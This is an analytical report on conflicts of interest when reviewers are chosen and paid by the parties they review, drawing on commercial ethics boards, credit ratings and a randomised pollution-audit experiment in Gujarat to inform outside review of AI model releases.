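# Reviewers chosen and paid by the party under review: evidence from commercial ethics boards and credit ratings, and what it means for AI release review

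## How reviewers came to be chosen and paid by those they review

A drug company cannot test a new compound on people until an ethics committee has approved the plan, and a company that wants to borrow by selling bonds usually needs a rating agency's opinion of them first. In this report, a reviewer is any outside body that judges whether a product, study, security or AI model meets a standard. A reviewer may be a public authority, but it is often a private firm that the party seeking approval pays and usually chooses. This arrangement is called client payment.

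A reviewer that depends on a client for business may go easy on that client. Defenders of client payment reply that a reviewer needs a good reputation to stay in business, that somebody has to pay, and that reviewers on a university or government payroll have their own loyalties. People in credit rating and in the ethics review of medical research have argued about this long enough to leave a record. Client payment was not the norm in either industry at the start.

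### Ethics boards for hire

An institutional review board (IRB) is a US committee that must approve most research on human subjects before it starts. Congress made such boards a condition of federal health research funding in the National Research Act of 1974. Two years earlier, a news report had exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service followed hundreds of African American men, some of them with syphilis, and did not offer the sick men penicillin after it became the standard treatment. According to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by Congress's auditors, a board has at least five members, who check whether the study keeps risks low, whether volunteers will know enough to decide about taking part, and whether the researchers choose their subjects fairly. The board can approve the plan, demand changes or refuse it, and it must review riskier studies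 again at least once a year. Much of this requires judgement, so two careful boards can reach different decisions on the same plan.

Most early ethics boards were in universities and hospitals, where volunteers reviewed their own colleagues' work. The national commission that Congress set up in 1974 favored this arrangement because a local committee knows the investigators and the conditions on site.

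Research then moved out of the universities. *Protection of Human Subjects; Standards for Institutional Review Boards for Clinical Investigations* (1981), a rule from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, extended board review to studies outside institutions, including those that doctors run from their own offices. Objectors warned that existing boards would face a tremendous extra burden. The FDA answered that professional and local medical societies would form new ones. It said doctors without an institution could also go to medical schools, community hospitals, state health agencies and nonprofit foundations, among other places. A doctor working for a sponsor (the company behind a study) could use a board that the sponsor itself had created. The FDA's list did not include companies that sell reviews for profit, but such companies were soon operating.

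Commenters also asked who would pay. One suggested that sponsors could, provided they had no part in selecting the board's members. FDA left the matter to the parties. It estimated that a review would cost about $100, which it considered insignificant compared with the cost of a trial. The agency thus required thousands of extra reviews without specifying who would supply them or on what terms.

Commercial IRBs, which are businesses outside the research institution that review studies for a fee, filled the gap. The oldest, Western Institutional Review Board, had been in business since 1968, but the 1981 rule enlarged the market. *Institutional Review Boards* (1998), by the Office of Inspector General, the US health department's internal watchdog, reported at least 15 such boards, at least ten of them founded after 1980. The FDA credited its 1981 rule for the growth, while the inspectors also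 pointed to the rise in commercially sponsored research. Official reports call these boards "independent" only because they have no tie to the institution doing the research. Almost all were for-profit, and they depended on drug and device makers for most of their work. By 2021 independent boards reviewed 48 percent of the investigational drug research in FDA's data, according to GAO.

Commercial boards were attractive in large part because they were fast. Those that the inspectors interviewed reported an initial decision in about 11 days on average, against about 37 at the academic centres the inspectors visited. Commercial boards paid their members and could call a meeting at short notice; one met four times a week. The comparison somewhat overstates their advantage, because the boards reported their own figures and some of their officials said that manufacturers' plans arrive well prepared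 and need little revision. A single board could also cover a trial spread over many sites, and its members were unlikely to be friends of the investigator.

In an early criticism, *Ethics Review for Sale* (Lemmens and Freedman, 2000) argued that commercial boards, whose job includes keeping conflicts of interest out of research, have a structural conflict themselves. The best-known exchange on this point is *Should Society Allow Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?* (Emanuel, Lemmens and Elliot, 2006). Emanuel defended commercial boards, calling profit status "a tax designation, not a quality indicator". He argued that university boards judge colleagues, that their employers want the research money and prestige, and that many of them charge companies similar fees. Lemmens and Elliot replied that they objected to commercial boards drawing their income from the companies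 under review, which can go elsewhere if they dislike a decision, and not to the boards' tax status.

Emanuel is right that there is no conflict-free board to use as a comparison. But sponsors' freedom to go to another board is a separate problem from the fee, and it is worse in privately funded research, where sponsors have wide discretion over which board to use. The 1998 inspectors noted that a sponsor whose plan one board had faulted could hire a second without mentioning the first. Some commercial boards themselves wanted a federal rule requiring sponsors to disclose earlier reviews. The FDA considered such a rule but withdrew it in 2006 after concluding, according to Khin-Maung-Gyi's *The History and Role of Institutional Review Boards* (2009), that there was no evidence of abusive "answer shopping". That conclusion is weak reassurance because, without a duty to disclose, the second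 board may be unable to tell that there was a first.

### Credit ratings and the switch to issuer-pays

A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell, and the borrower who first sells it is called the issuer. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely the issuer is to repay. White (2013) explains in *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies* that every lender wants to know whether it will be repaid, but small institutions and individuals lack the scale to investigate each borrower, so they turn to a specialist. Standard & Poor's (S&P), one of the three big agencies, grades bonds from AAA (extremely strong capacity to pay) down to D (default). Bonds rated BBB− or above are "investment grade", and those rated lower are "speculative", or "junk".

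Credit rating agencies first sold their ratings to investors. In 1909 John Moody published a manual rating the bonds of American railroads and sold it to investors in those bonds. Poor's, a forerunner of S&P, began selling ratings to investors in 1916, and Fitch did the same in 1924.

Regulators also began to use ratings, because they wanted banks to hold safe assets and the agencies already published a measure of safety. Starting with banks in 1936, US authorities wrote ratings into the rules on what financial institutions could hold. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, began to designate the agencies whose ratings would count for such purposes. These rules made a rating more like a licence, because some institutions could not buy a bond that missed the required grade, even if their own analysts thought it was safe.

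In the early 1970s the large rating agencies stopped relying on fees from investors and began to charge bond issuers. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) dates S&P's change to 1974, four years after Moody's. The usual explanation, repeated in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009), is that photocopiers let subscribers cheaply copy rating manuals and pass them around, so fewer investors had a reason to pay for their own.

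Photocopying explains why the agencies needed a new customer, but not why issuers were willing to become one. The other common explanations concern what issuers gained. White points out that an accurate rating is valuable on both sides of the market, because a sound borrower wants to set itself apart from shaky ones. Regulators also relied on ratings, so an issuer without a good one lost access to regulated buyers. On this account, issuer-pays solved a real problem, and its defenders can fairly ask who else would have paid for a rating that everyone could then read for free. The model has also proved hard to leave. Of the ten agencies with US certification in early 2013, only Egan-Jones charged investors alone, and two others, Kroll and Morningstar, were moving towards issuer-pays after buying agencies that had charged investors. Whether the change made ratings more lenient is disputed. Jiang,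 Stanford and Xie (2012) found that S&P's ratings rose after its switch, while *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) suggests that the higher ratings were more informative.

For about thirty years few people worried much about this, until the product being rated changed. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a security made by pooling debts, such as bonds backed by mortgages, and selling claims on the pool in layers of differing risk, called tranches. Suppose a bank pools $100 million of debt and sells a senior tranche of $80 million, a middle one of $15 million and a bottom one of $5 million. Losses fall on the bottom tranche first, then the middle, then the senior. A $4 million loss falls entirely on the bottom tranche. A $12 million loss wipes out the bottom tranche and takes $7 million from the middle one, but the senior holders are still repaid in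 full. They lose money only if losses exceed $20 million.

Whether the senior tranche deserves AAA therefore depends on the chance of a very bad outcome, and that depends heavily on whether the debts in the pool would default together. Small changes in assumptions about this can change the rating, so competent analysts can disagree in good faith. The issuer also has more control over its rating than an ordinary company does, because it can redraw the tranches or swap the debts in the pool until an agency's method yields the grade the issuer wants. Issuance of such CDOs grew from under $10 billion in 2000 to nearly $200 billion in 2006, according to figures that Skreta and Veldkamp cite.

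### Four channels from payment to leniency

People who complain that "the client pays the reviewer" often have different mechanisms in mind. There are at least four, and they require different remedies.

In *forum shopping*, the client approaches several honest reviewers, or chooses among them, and uses the most favourable verdict. For example, a bank may ask two agencies for private provisional opinions on a new security, known in the trade as shadow ratings, and pay to publish only the higher one. Even if both agencies are honest and err upwards and downwards equally often, the higher of their two ratings will be too high on average. Skreta and Veldkamp assumed honest agencies and relied on forum shopping alone to show that ratings could stay inflated even if the agencies' own conflicts of interest were removed.

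*Catering* happens when a reviewer relaxes its own standard to win or keep a client. For example, a rating agency whose method supports an AA rating might give AAA because the bank has ten more deals coming this year. The verdict is then false, or at least not the one the reviewer would have reached without the fee at stake. This can happen even if the client asks for nothing and never approaches a second agency, as long as the reviewer knows the client could go elsewhere.

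With *narrowed scope or access*, the reviewer applies the same standard, but the client limits what the reviewer examines. A developer might hire a firm to test whether an AI model helps with hacking, leave biological weapons out of the contract, and then publish a clean report. Every statement in the report can be true, but it does harm when readers assume that it also clears the model of risks the firm didn't test.

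*Unconscious bias* is the hardest to see, because the reviewer means to be fair. An accountant might find a client's figure for a borderline valuation reasonable, unaware that they would have doubted it if the other side had been paying. Lemmens and Elliot similarly observe that it is rarely possible to know whether money has improperly swayed an ethics board member, which is why conflict-of-interest rules try to keep people out of positions where it could.

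All four can occur in a single review, and over time any of them may lead to capture, a lasting shift in which a reviewer or regulator comes to serve those it reviews. They need separate names because a remedy for one may not fix the others. A rule that clients must disclose every earlier review would expose forum shopping but do little about catering. Taking the choice of reviewer away from the client would reduce both, but would not help much if the client still decided what the reviewer could see.

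### Review before an AI release

In an AI release review, reviewers judge whether a developer should put a new model into use and on what terms, including who gets access, with which safeguards, and after what further testing. If the developer runs the model on its own computers and offers access over the internet, it can add restrictions later or withdraw the model. If it releases the model with open weights, anyone can download the trained parameters, run the model privately and remove its safeguards. In practice nobody can reverse such a release, so a lenient verdict is riskier. Developers now bring in outside reviewers partly for expertise they may lack, such as in biology, and partly because customers, governments and the public have limited trust in a company's assessment of its own product. The developer usually picks the reviewer and controls its access to the model, although not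 every reviewer takes a fee.

The question for AI, as for drugs and bonds, is whether being chosen and paid by the client makes reviewers more lenient, by how much, and what reduces the effect. Approval rates alone are not enough to tell, because a commercial board may approve more studies if manufacturers send it better plans, and an agency may rate an issuer highly because the issuer is sound. To show that payment is the cause, researchers have to compare verdicts on the same or closely similar things under different payers, or check the verdicts against what turned out to be true.

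## What economic models predict

Economists have built formal models of both forum shopping and catering, mostly for credit ratings, and the simplest case involves no dishonesty. Such models can show when leniency would be profitable, and so where to look for it, but they can't establish that real reviewers are lenient.

### Shopping among honest reviewers

Suppose a company has a bad proposal, and each honest reviewer would wrongly approve it with probability p. A single reviewer rejects it with probability 1 − p. If n reviewers make their errors independently, they all reject it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one approves is therefore

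1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each reviewer independently approves with probability p = 0.1 and the company can try up to n = 5 reviewers, the chance that all five reject is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent, so the company gets its approval about 41 percent of the time. The chance of approval is 19 percent with two reviewers and 65 percent with ten. Because the company can stop at the first approval, it commissions about four reviews on average when the limit is five.

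Shopping for reviewers also helps good proposals get approved. If reviewers wrongly reject one good proposal in ten, a company with a good proposal and five tries is almost certain to get through, and defenders of client choice can fairly count that as a benefit. But shopping makes approval less reliable for the people who depend on it. Suppose half of all proposals are bad and reviewers wrongly approve one bad proposal in ten. If each company gets one review, 10 percent of approved proposals are bad. If each can try five reviewers, 29 percent are bad, even though no reviewer has changed its standard.

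Ratings on a scale behave the same way. Suppose each agency reports the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The higher of two ratings equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average is unbiased and the expected gap is 2σ/√π, so the higher rating exceeds the truth by σ/√π on average, or about 0.56σ. With three ratings, the expected distance from lowest to highest is 3σ/√π, and by symmetry the highest exceeds the truth by half that distance on average, or about 0.85σ. If σ is one notch on the rating scale, an issuer that publishes the best of three honest ratings gains most of a notch on average.

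Both results assume that errors are independent. Reviewers who read the same data with the same methods tend to make the same mistakes, so the party under review gains less by shopping among them. If the five reviewers all reached the same verdict in half of all cases and judged independently in the rest, the 41 percent would fall to about 25 percent. If they always agreed, it would fall to 10 percent. For ratings, a correlation of r between the agencies' errors multiplies the bias by √(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.5 cuts 0.56σ to 0.40σ and 0.85σ to 0.60σ. However, adding reviewers does not correct a mistake that they all share.

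Disclosing every attempt changes what other people can conclude, though it leaves each verdict the same. An investor who sees all the ratings can average them, which removes the bias and shrinks the typical error to σ/√n. Even an investor who sees only the highest rating can subtract 0.85σ if they know it was the best of three. The effect is stronger for approvals. With the error rates above, and half of all proposals bad, the odds are 729 to 1 that a proposal with one approval and four rejections is bad. But if the law lets a project go ahead on any single approval, the bad proposal still has a 41 percent chance of going ahead unless somebody acts on the rejections. A duty to disclose earlier reviews therefore needs either a later reviewer who takes the earlier reviewers' reasons seriously or a rule about what effect a rejection has.

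### Why complexity makes shopping worse

Skreta and Veldkamp built their model of honest agencies to explain why inflated ratings became a general worry only about thirty years after issuers began to pay. In the model, an issuer knows what a risky asset is worth and has a fixed amount of it to sell to investors who dislike risk. Two agencies can rate the asset. The issuer decides whether to get a private rating from one agency and, after seeing it, whether to get another. It then chooses which ratings to publish, paying a fee for each one. Investors bid in an auction that sets a single price for all of them.

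When deciding what to publish, the issuer faces a trade-off. Publishing two ratings raises the price by making investors surer of what they are buying, but hiding the lower one raises it by making the asset look better. If two agencies value a bond at 100 and 99, publishing the 99 barely hurts the bond's appearance and removes some doubt, so the issuer may well pay to publish both. If the values are 100 and 80, it will probably hide the 80. In this model, an asset is more complex when honest ratings scatter more widely around its true value. More complex assets therefore produce wider gaps between ratings, so issuers have more reason to hide the lower rating, and the one they publish is further from the true value.

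Complexity increases the bias only up to a point. When an asset is so complex that ratings carry almost no information, investors largely ignore them and issuers stop paying for them. In the paper's numerical example, the number of private ratings an issuer buys rises from one to two as complexity grows, then falls back to one and finally to zero, where the bias disappears. The bias is therefore a problem for products that are hard enough to rate that agencies disagree, but not so hard that investors ignore the ratings. An issuer that expects to shop for ratings may even prefer a more complex design, because wider disagreement raises the best rating it can hope for, and under some conditions that outweighs the extra risk. If it had to publish every rating, it would always choose the simpler design, which investors find less risky.

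All this depends on investors failing to correct for the selection. If they knew that issuers hid low ratings, they would treat a missing rating as bad news, and issuers would have to publish everything. Skreta and Veldkamp defend their assumption by arguing that past data came mostly from simple assets, whose ratings were close to unbiased, and that investors who had not noticed the shift to more complex assets would need a long run of outcomes to detect it. That is plausible for the first years of a new product, but harder to believe of large professional buyers over a longer period. They concede that investors may have learned from the crisis, in which case issuers would no longer gain from shopping for ratings.

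In the model, the obvious remedies may not help. More agencies give the issuer more ratings to choose from, so the bias stays the same or grows. If investors paid instead, they would have no reason to choose ratings that mislead them about how much to bid. But a rating costs roughly the same to produce however many people buy it. If it costs $100,000 and a hundred investors buy it, each pays $1,000, but an investor who expects nobody else to buy it would have to pay the full $100,000 and may go without. Some investors would also avoid paying by inferring what better-informed bidders know from the asset's price. The market for ratings could then collapse, and a biased rating may be better than none. This danger is smaller when the buyers are big institutions that would pay for information themselves, as most buyers of complex credit products were.

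Mandatory disclosure solves the problem in theory, but Skreta and Veldkamp doubt that regulators could enforce it. An agency can informally tell an issuer what rating a security would probably get, without ever issuing one. An issuer that dislikes a proposed rating can also alter the security slightly so that the rating no longer applies.

### When an agency bends its own verdict

The usual complaint about client payment is that it makes rating agencies dishonest. Assuming honest agencies is a useful simplification, but it leaves out this possibility. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) allows an agency to lie and examines when it would. The model has an issuer, one or two agencies, and two types of investor: sophisticated investors, who understand the agency's incentives, and trusting investors, who take the rating at face value. Trusting investors may do this because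 they manage other people's pensions and their own pay depends little on the results.

The investment is good or bad with equal probability, and only a bad one can default. The agency posts its fee, studies the investment and receives an imperfect signal of its quality. It then proposes a rating, and the issuer pays only if it wants that rating published. Investors decide how much to buy and later see whether the investment defaults. The model assumes that after a default, investors can tell an honest mistake from a lie, and that they ignore a lying agency from then on.

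Nobody pays to publish a bad rating, so an agency with a bad signal must choose between its fee and the truth. Call the fee F, the probability that the signal is correct e, the probability that a bad investment defaults d, and the value of the agency's future business R. The agency inflates the rating if

F > e × d × R.

Suppose the signal is right 90 percent of the time, a bad investment defaults 20 percent of the time, and future business is worth $6 million. Lying then costs the agency an average of $1.08 million in lost future business, which is more than it would gain from a $1 million fee. If a boom halves the chance of default, the expected cost falls to $540,000 and the same fee makes lying profitable. The model also predicts more inflation for clients who bring repeat business or very large deals, because they have more to offer the agency.

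The trusting investors determine how large F can be. Sophisticated investors know that a good rating is uninformative if the agency gives one to everything, so they will not pay extra for a security that has one. If all investors were like that, an inflated rating would be worthless to the issuer. On this account, payment by the client is not enough to cause inflation. Ratings are inflated only if the fee also depends on the rating and enough investors still trust it.

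The paper's most surprising result is that one honest agency yields a larger total benefit than two honest rivals when there are enough trusting investors to make shopping for ratings worthwhile. A second agency adds information, but it also gives the issuer a second chance at a good rating. If honest agencies are right 90 percent of the time, one agency mistakenly approves a bad investment 10 percent of the time, while at least one of two does so 19 percent of the time, as calculated above. The issuer can publish the good rating, discard the bad one, and set a price so high that only trusting investors pay it. Sophisticated investors, who would have bought at a fair price, stay out. If agencies inflate their ratings, one does as much harm as two, and investors and issuers together would be better off with none.

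The exception is when competition makes agencies honest, since two honest rivals are better than one inflating monopolist. Competition can do this by reducing what an agency could charge for an inflated rating, but only when few investors are trusting and the second opinion adds little. A monopolist also has more future business to protect, which gives it a stronger reason to be honest. In a two-period version of the model, where future profits determine what a reputation is worth, the exception disappears because the same condition determines whether one agency or two will be honest. These results are a good reason to doubt that more reviewers mean better reviews. They are a weaker reason to want a monopoly because, as Skreta and Veldkamp note, a regulated monopolist has little incentive to be reliable. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh raise a similar worry about competition for a different reason.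 In their model, rival agencies cut their fees, put in less effort and produce less accurate ratings.

Bolton and colleagues recommend that issuers pay up front, whatever the rating. This removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings but still lets the issuer hide a bad one, so they also recommend automatic disclosure of every rating an issuer pays for. An agency that has already been paid has little reason to work hard, so they also want somebody to oversee the agencies' methods.

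The best way to pay for a rating depends partly on how much a thorough review costs. Bizzotto and Vigier, in *Fees, Reputation and Information Production in the Credit Rating Industry*, find that upfront fees are better for society if information is cheap enough to gather, but that fees contingent on the outcome are better in some other cases. This supports an argument for the existing fees, because when investigation is expensive, the prospect of a fee for a rating that investors trust may be what makes it worth doing.

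### Is reputation enough?

Rating agencies argue that selling false ratings would be against their own interest. Issuers pay for ratings only because investors believe them, so an agency that sells one false AAA earns one fee and risks all its later ones. By this argument, the large, established agencies that critics distrust most have the most to lose, and agencies don't need to be virtuous or supervised to rate honestly. *Deeply and Persistently Conflicted* (Lynch 2009) rejects the argument but says its appeal is one explanation for the light regulation of US rating agencies.

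Formal models support a version of this defence. Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, present a model in which reputation ensures that ratings reflect sound assessments even though issuers pay. They accept that some distortion will always remain, because whoever buys a rating need not reveal it. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (2025) finds that reputation has a more limited effect. It models an online marketplace that takes a commission on sales and also scores its sellers. The marketplace gains by inflating the scores, but only up to a point, because it needs buyers to keep trusting them.

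*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) tests the defence more severely. Its model has one agency, a series of issuers with new projects, and investors who do not know whether the agency is committed to telling the truth or will publish whatever maximises its profit over time. In each period the agency learns the quality of a project and publishes a rating. It earns a fee only if the rating is high enough for the project to go ahead. Investors then see how the project turns out and revise their opinion of the agency.

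Jeon and Lovo (2013) explain in their survey of these models, *Credit Rating Industry*, that a better reputation lets the agency charge more for a high rating. An opportunistic agency therefore has reason to rate honestly while it earns investors' trust. Once it has that trust, another honest rating would add little to its reputation, and it can earn a large fee by giving an inflated one. Mathis and colleagues show that reputation keeps the agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. When complex products become a major source of income, there is always some chance that an opportunistic agency will be too lax, and it is certain to inflate ratings once its reputation is good enough.

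A calculation much simpler than theirs shows why the mix of income matters. Say an agency earns C a year from complex products and W from everything else, and this year's C depends on an inflated rating. Investors catch the lie with probability q, and being caught costs the agency K years of its total income. Inflation pays if C > qK(C + W), or, dividing both sides by total income, if

C/(C + W) > qK.

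With a 10 percent chance of being caught and five years of income at stake, qK is 0.5, so the agency stays honest as long as complex products bring in no more than half its income. The prospect of losing its ordinary business if caught cheating keeps it honest. An opportunistic reviewer that has not yet cheated can also have a long clean record, so such a record does not prove to anyone choosing a reviewer that the reviewer is honest.

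The other models that Jeon and Lovo review add further conditions. An agency that doubts its own analysis may protect its reputation by repeating what everyone already expects. A new agency that must prove itself quickly may also lack credibility, because it cannot wait for its accuracy to show. A reviewer with paying clients also has two reputations to manage, and they can conflict. Investors may value strictness, but an issuer with a weak project wants an agency known for leniency.

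For reputation to discipline a reviewer, people must be able to see its failures, see them soon, and trace them to the review. The first requirement is hard to meet when failures are rare. Suppose a sound AAA security defaults once in a thousand cases, and a lax agency gives the same grade to securities that default once in a hundred. After rating a hundred independent securities, the lax agency still has a 37 percent chance of having seen no defaults. It would take about 300 to give a 95 percent chance of at least one default, and more when defaults are correlated, as they are among securities that depend on the same housing market.

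Delay also weakens the threat. An agency that discounts the future at 10 percent a year values a loss ten years away at 39 percent of its eventual amount. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, let the value of reputation vary with economic conditions and find that agencies are more likely to issue inaccurate ratings in booms than in recessions. The effect is stronger if conditions tend to return to normal, because a boom that is expected to end offers high fees now and leaves less future income to protect. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh also find lower rating quality for new types of security, which have not yet been through a downturn.

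Tracing a failure to the review may be the hardest part. Bolton and colleagues admit that it is "somewhat extreme" to assume investors can always recognise a lie after a default. An agency can blame bad luck or a model the whole industry used. If investors recognised only half of all lies, the expected cost of a lie would halve, and the agency would need twice as much future business at stake to stay honest.

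Bond ratings meet these requirements better than most reviews do. Defaults are public and dated, and the agency's grade is on record. A volunteer who joined a trial after a poor explanation of its risks may never learn that an ethics board should have demanded a better one. If the volunteer is hurt, the cause may be the drug rather than the review. Harm from a released AI model could be at least as hard to trace. So even if reputation disciplines rating agencies, it may not discipline other reviewers. But if it fails even for bonds, that would be strong evidence against relying on it elsewhere.

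### When the rules require a good verdict

Regulation can make a rating worth buying even if nobody believes it, whereas the reputation defence assumes that clients buy a verdict because readers believe it. If a bank may hold less capital against a AAA bond, and this saves it $1 million, the issuer can charge more for the bond and pay an agency well for the grade. Jeon and Lovo call this the "regulatory license" view of ratings, and note that the big agencies stayed powerful after the financial crisis damaged their reputations. They think there is some truth in both this view and the reputation view.

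Opp, Opp and Harris, in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, model an agency whose ratings inform investors and also determine how regulators treat them. The agency commits to a rating standard, issuers who know their own quality decide whether to buy a rating, and investors then buy securities, gaining a regulatory advantage if they hold highly rated ones. Introducing this advantage always increases the volume of highly rated securities, but it may make ratings more or less informative, depending on its size. A rise in high ratings therefore does not by itself prove that ratings have become less informative. The general danger, according to Jeon and Lovo, is that an agency has less reason to gather good information when it can sell even an uninformative rating.

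Cole and Cooley defend client payment by arguing that regulators' reliance on ratings, not issuers' fees, caused the damage. This defence applies less well to fields where the law requires the verdict. A drug company needs an ethics board's approval whatever the board's reputation, though a good reputation may still help the board attract cautious sponsors.

### Predictions that data could refute

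These models disagree enough for evidence to tell some of them apart.

- If honest shopping matters, securities with one published rating should later do worse than securities with the same grade from two or three agencies, because some of the missing ratings were lower. The difference should be largest for complex products. Studies of CDO ratings can check this.
- If shopping is the whole story, an agency's private ratings, including the ones that issuers never published, should be right on average. Catering predicts that they will be too high, and that the same agency will be kinder to a large repeat client than to a small one with an equally risky security.
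- New rivals should make published verdicts more lenient, according to both Skreta and Veldkamp and Bolton and colleagues. If entry makes verdicts stricter or more accurate, either the trusting readers in these models are rarer than assumed or rivals compete on their good names after all. The existing data on entry point both ways.
- Accuracy should be worst in booms, and among agencies that depend most on the product they are rating.
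- If regulators' reliance on ratings is to blame, the excess of generous grades should cluster just above the thresholds in the rules, and should shrink when regulators stop using ratings.
- If reputation works, an agency whose failures become public should lose clients or have to cut its fees. An agency that keeps both, although no rule obliges anyone to use it, would be strong evidence against the defence.

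All of these models assume that dishonest reviewers act out of calculated self-interest, so leniency should disappear when no fee depends on the verdict and the reviewer has no future business to win. If people still favour the side that hired them when both incentives are absent, unconscious bias is a better explanation, and neither upfront fees nor a valuable reputation would be enough to remove it.

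## Randomised experiments on who picks and pays the reviewer

Experimenters can separate the effect of client payment from other differences between clients by randomly assigning who picks the reviewer, who pays, or which side the reviewer believes it works for. The most informative of these experiments involved polluting factories in Gujarat, in western India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for failing to stop factory waste and sewage from entering an irrigation canal, according to 3ie (2019), one of the experiment's funders. The Gujarat High Court ordered third-party audits. From 1996, plants with high pollution potential had to hire and pay an outside auditor. The auditor's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and sent a yearly report to the plant and to the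 state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the safeguards the court added. Each audit team needed four members with relevant degrees and had to renew its certificate every two years. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. Even so, plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, while a proper one cost around 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type in the study. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the readings. The regulator barely looked at the reports, and industry cited this when it went to court,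 unsuccessfully, to have the audit requirement scrapped.

In 2009 the researchers and the regulator took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years. The other 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Four things changed for the 233:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
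- A central pool, raised for the study, paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to do the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges carried out back-checks, meaning that they repeated part of the auditor's work to see whether the report was true. They returned unannounced to a random 20 percent of readings and measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds but not the dates.
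- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. This kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the same colleges back-checked a sample of plants under the ordinary system. The auditors of those plants had no warning, and the results did not affect their pay or reach the regulator. The researchers could therefore compare reported and actual pollution under both sets of rules.

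### How often auditors hid violations

At the ordinary plants, auditors reported about 85 percent of readings as within the legal limit, but only 56 percent of back-check readings were. The difference of 29 percentage points is the paper's estimate of false compliance. About 44 percent of readings should have shown a violation, and auditors on balance hid roughly two-thirds of these.

The false readings tended to fall just under the limit. For suspended particulate matter (the fine particles and droplets in smoke), auditors reported that 7 percent of plants were over the limit, when the true figure was 59 percent. Nearly three-quarters of their readings lay between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious. The new rules greatly reduced both the false reports of compliance and the clustering just under the limit, but some distortion remained.

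| | Plant chooses and pays | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, all pollutants: audits minus back-checks | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Readings at 75–100% of the limit, all pollutants: audits minus back-checks | 27.0 points | 8.5 points |
| Particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit, audits | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit, back-checks | 19% | 14% |

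Some of the 29-point gap may have arisen because plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the back-checkers were. A plant could run its filters properly for the audit and switch them off afterwards, so even an honest auditor would record less pollution than a back-checker. But plants under the new rules also knew their audit dates, and their gap was only about 5 points. It is also hard to see how so many plants could have aimed their emissions at the narrow band just below the limit.

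The same audit firms reported differently under the new rules, so the change did not come simply from attracting better auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once, which let the researchers compare each firm with itself. Over the two years, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules than at an ordinary one. These firms could evidently measure pollution honestly, but often didn't when the plant was the customer. The within-firm result is less certain when the researchers compare each reading with its back-check, because they have far fewer such pairs. Between a quarter and just over a third of plants filed no audit in a given year, but adjusting for the kinds of plant that did file leaves the main findings much the same.

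### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had filed no audit. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average.) *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the economists' own research network, reports a 28 percent reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

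The size of the cut in pollution is less certain than the finding about false reports. A few ordinary plants had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1 percent of readings lowers the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues defend the original figure because those plants had a record of violations and other samples from them were also very dirty.

The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. This fits the way the regulator punished violations. When its own inspectors found a plant less than 50 percent over the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10 percent of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70 percent. The dirtiest plants therefore had the most to fear from an honest report, and plants slightly over the limit had little reason to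 clean up. Honest review probably would have achieved much less if the regulator had not punished violations.

The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. These estimates depend mostly on assumptions about how much harm pollution does.

### Four changes at once

Every plant under the new rules got all four changes, so the experiment measures their combined effect and not the effect of any one change. Testing every combination would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants each, and the researchers judged their sample too small to test the changes separately.

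This leaves defenders of client payment with a good reply. The ordinary auditors were doing a 40,000-rupee job for 24,000 rupees, and almost nobody checked their work. The experiment can't rule out that a minimum fee and regular back-checks would have produced honest reports even if plants had still chosen and paid their auditors. Duflo and colleagues answer with economic reasoning. They argue that without back-checks, auditors could pocket a higher fee or hand some of it back to the plant, and that with back-checks alone, a reputation for leniency would still bring in customers. They add that random assignment would not be enough if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work. I expect they are right about higher pay on its own, but the other two claims are harder to judge without a trial.

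The evidence on the separate changes is weaker. Reported pollution under the new rules fell through the first year, then rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary plants when the accuracy bonus began. The bonus is the most likely cause, but auditors also received new assignments that year and saw how their first-year readings scored for accuracy, and no group had the other three changes without the bonus. There is tentative evidence that back-checks also worked by themselves. Audit firms that had recently had a back-check reported more accurately at ordinary plants, perhaps because they realised those plants might be checked too. If so, the risk of a check can improve the work of an auditor whom the plant still chooses and pays.

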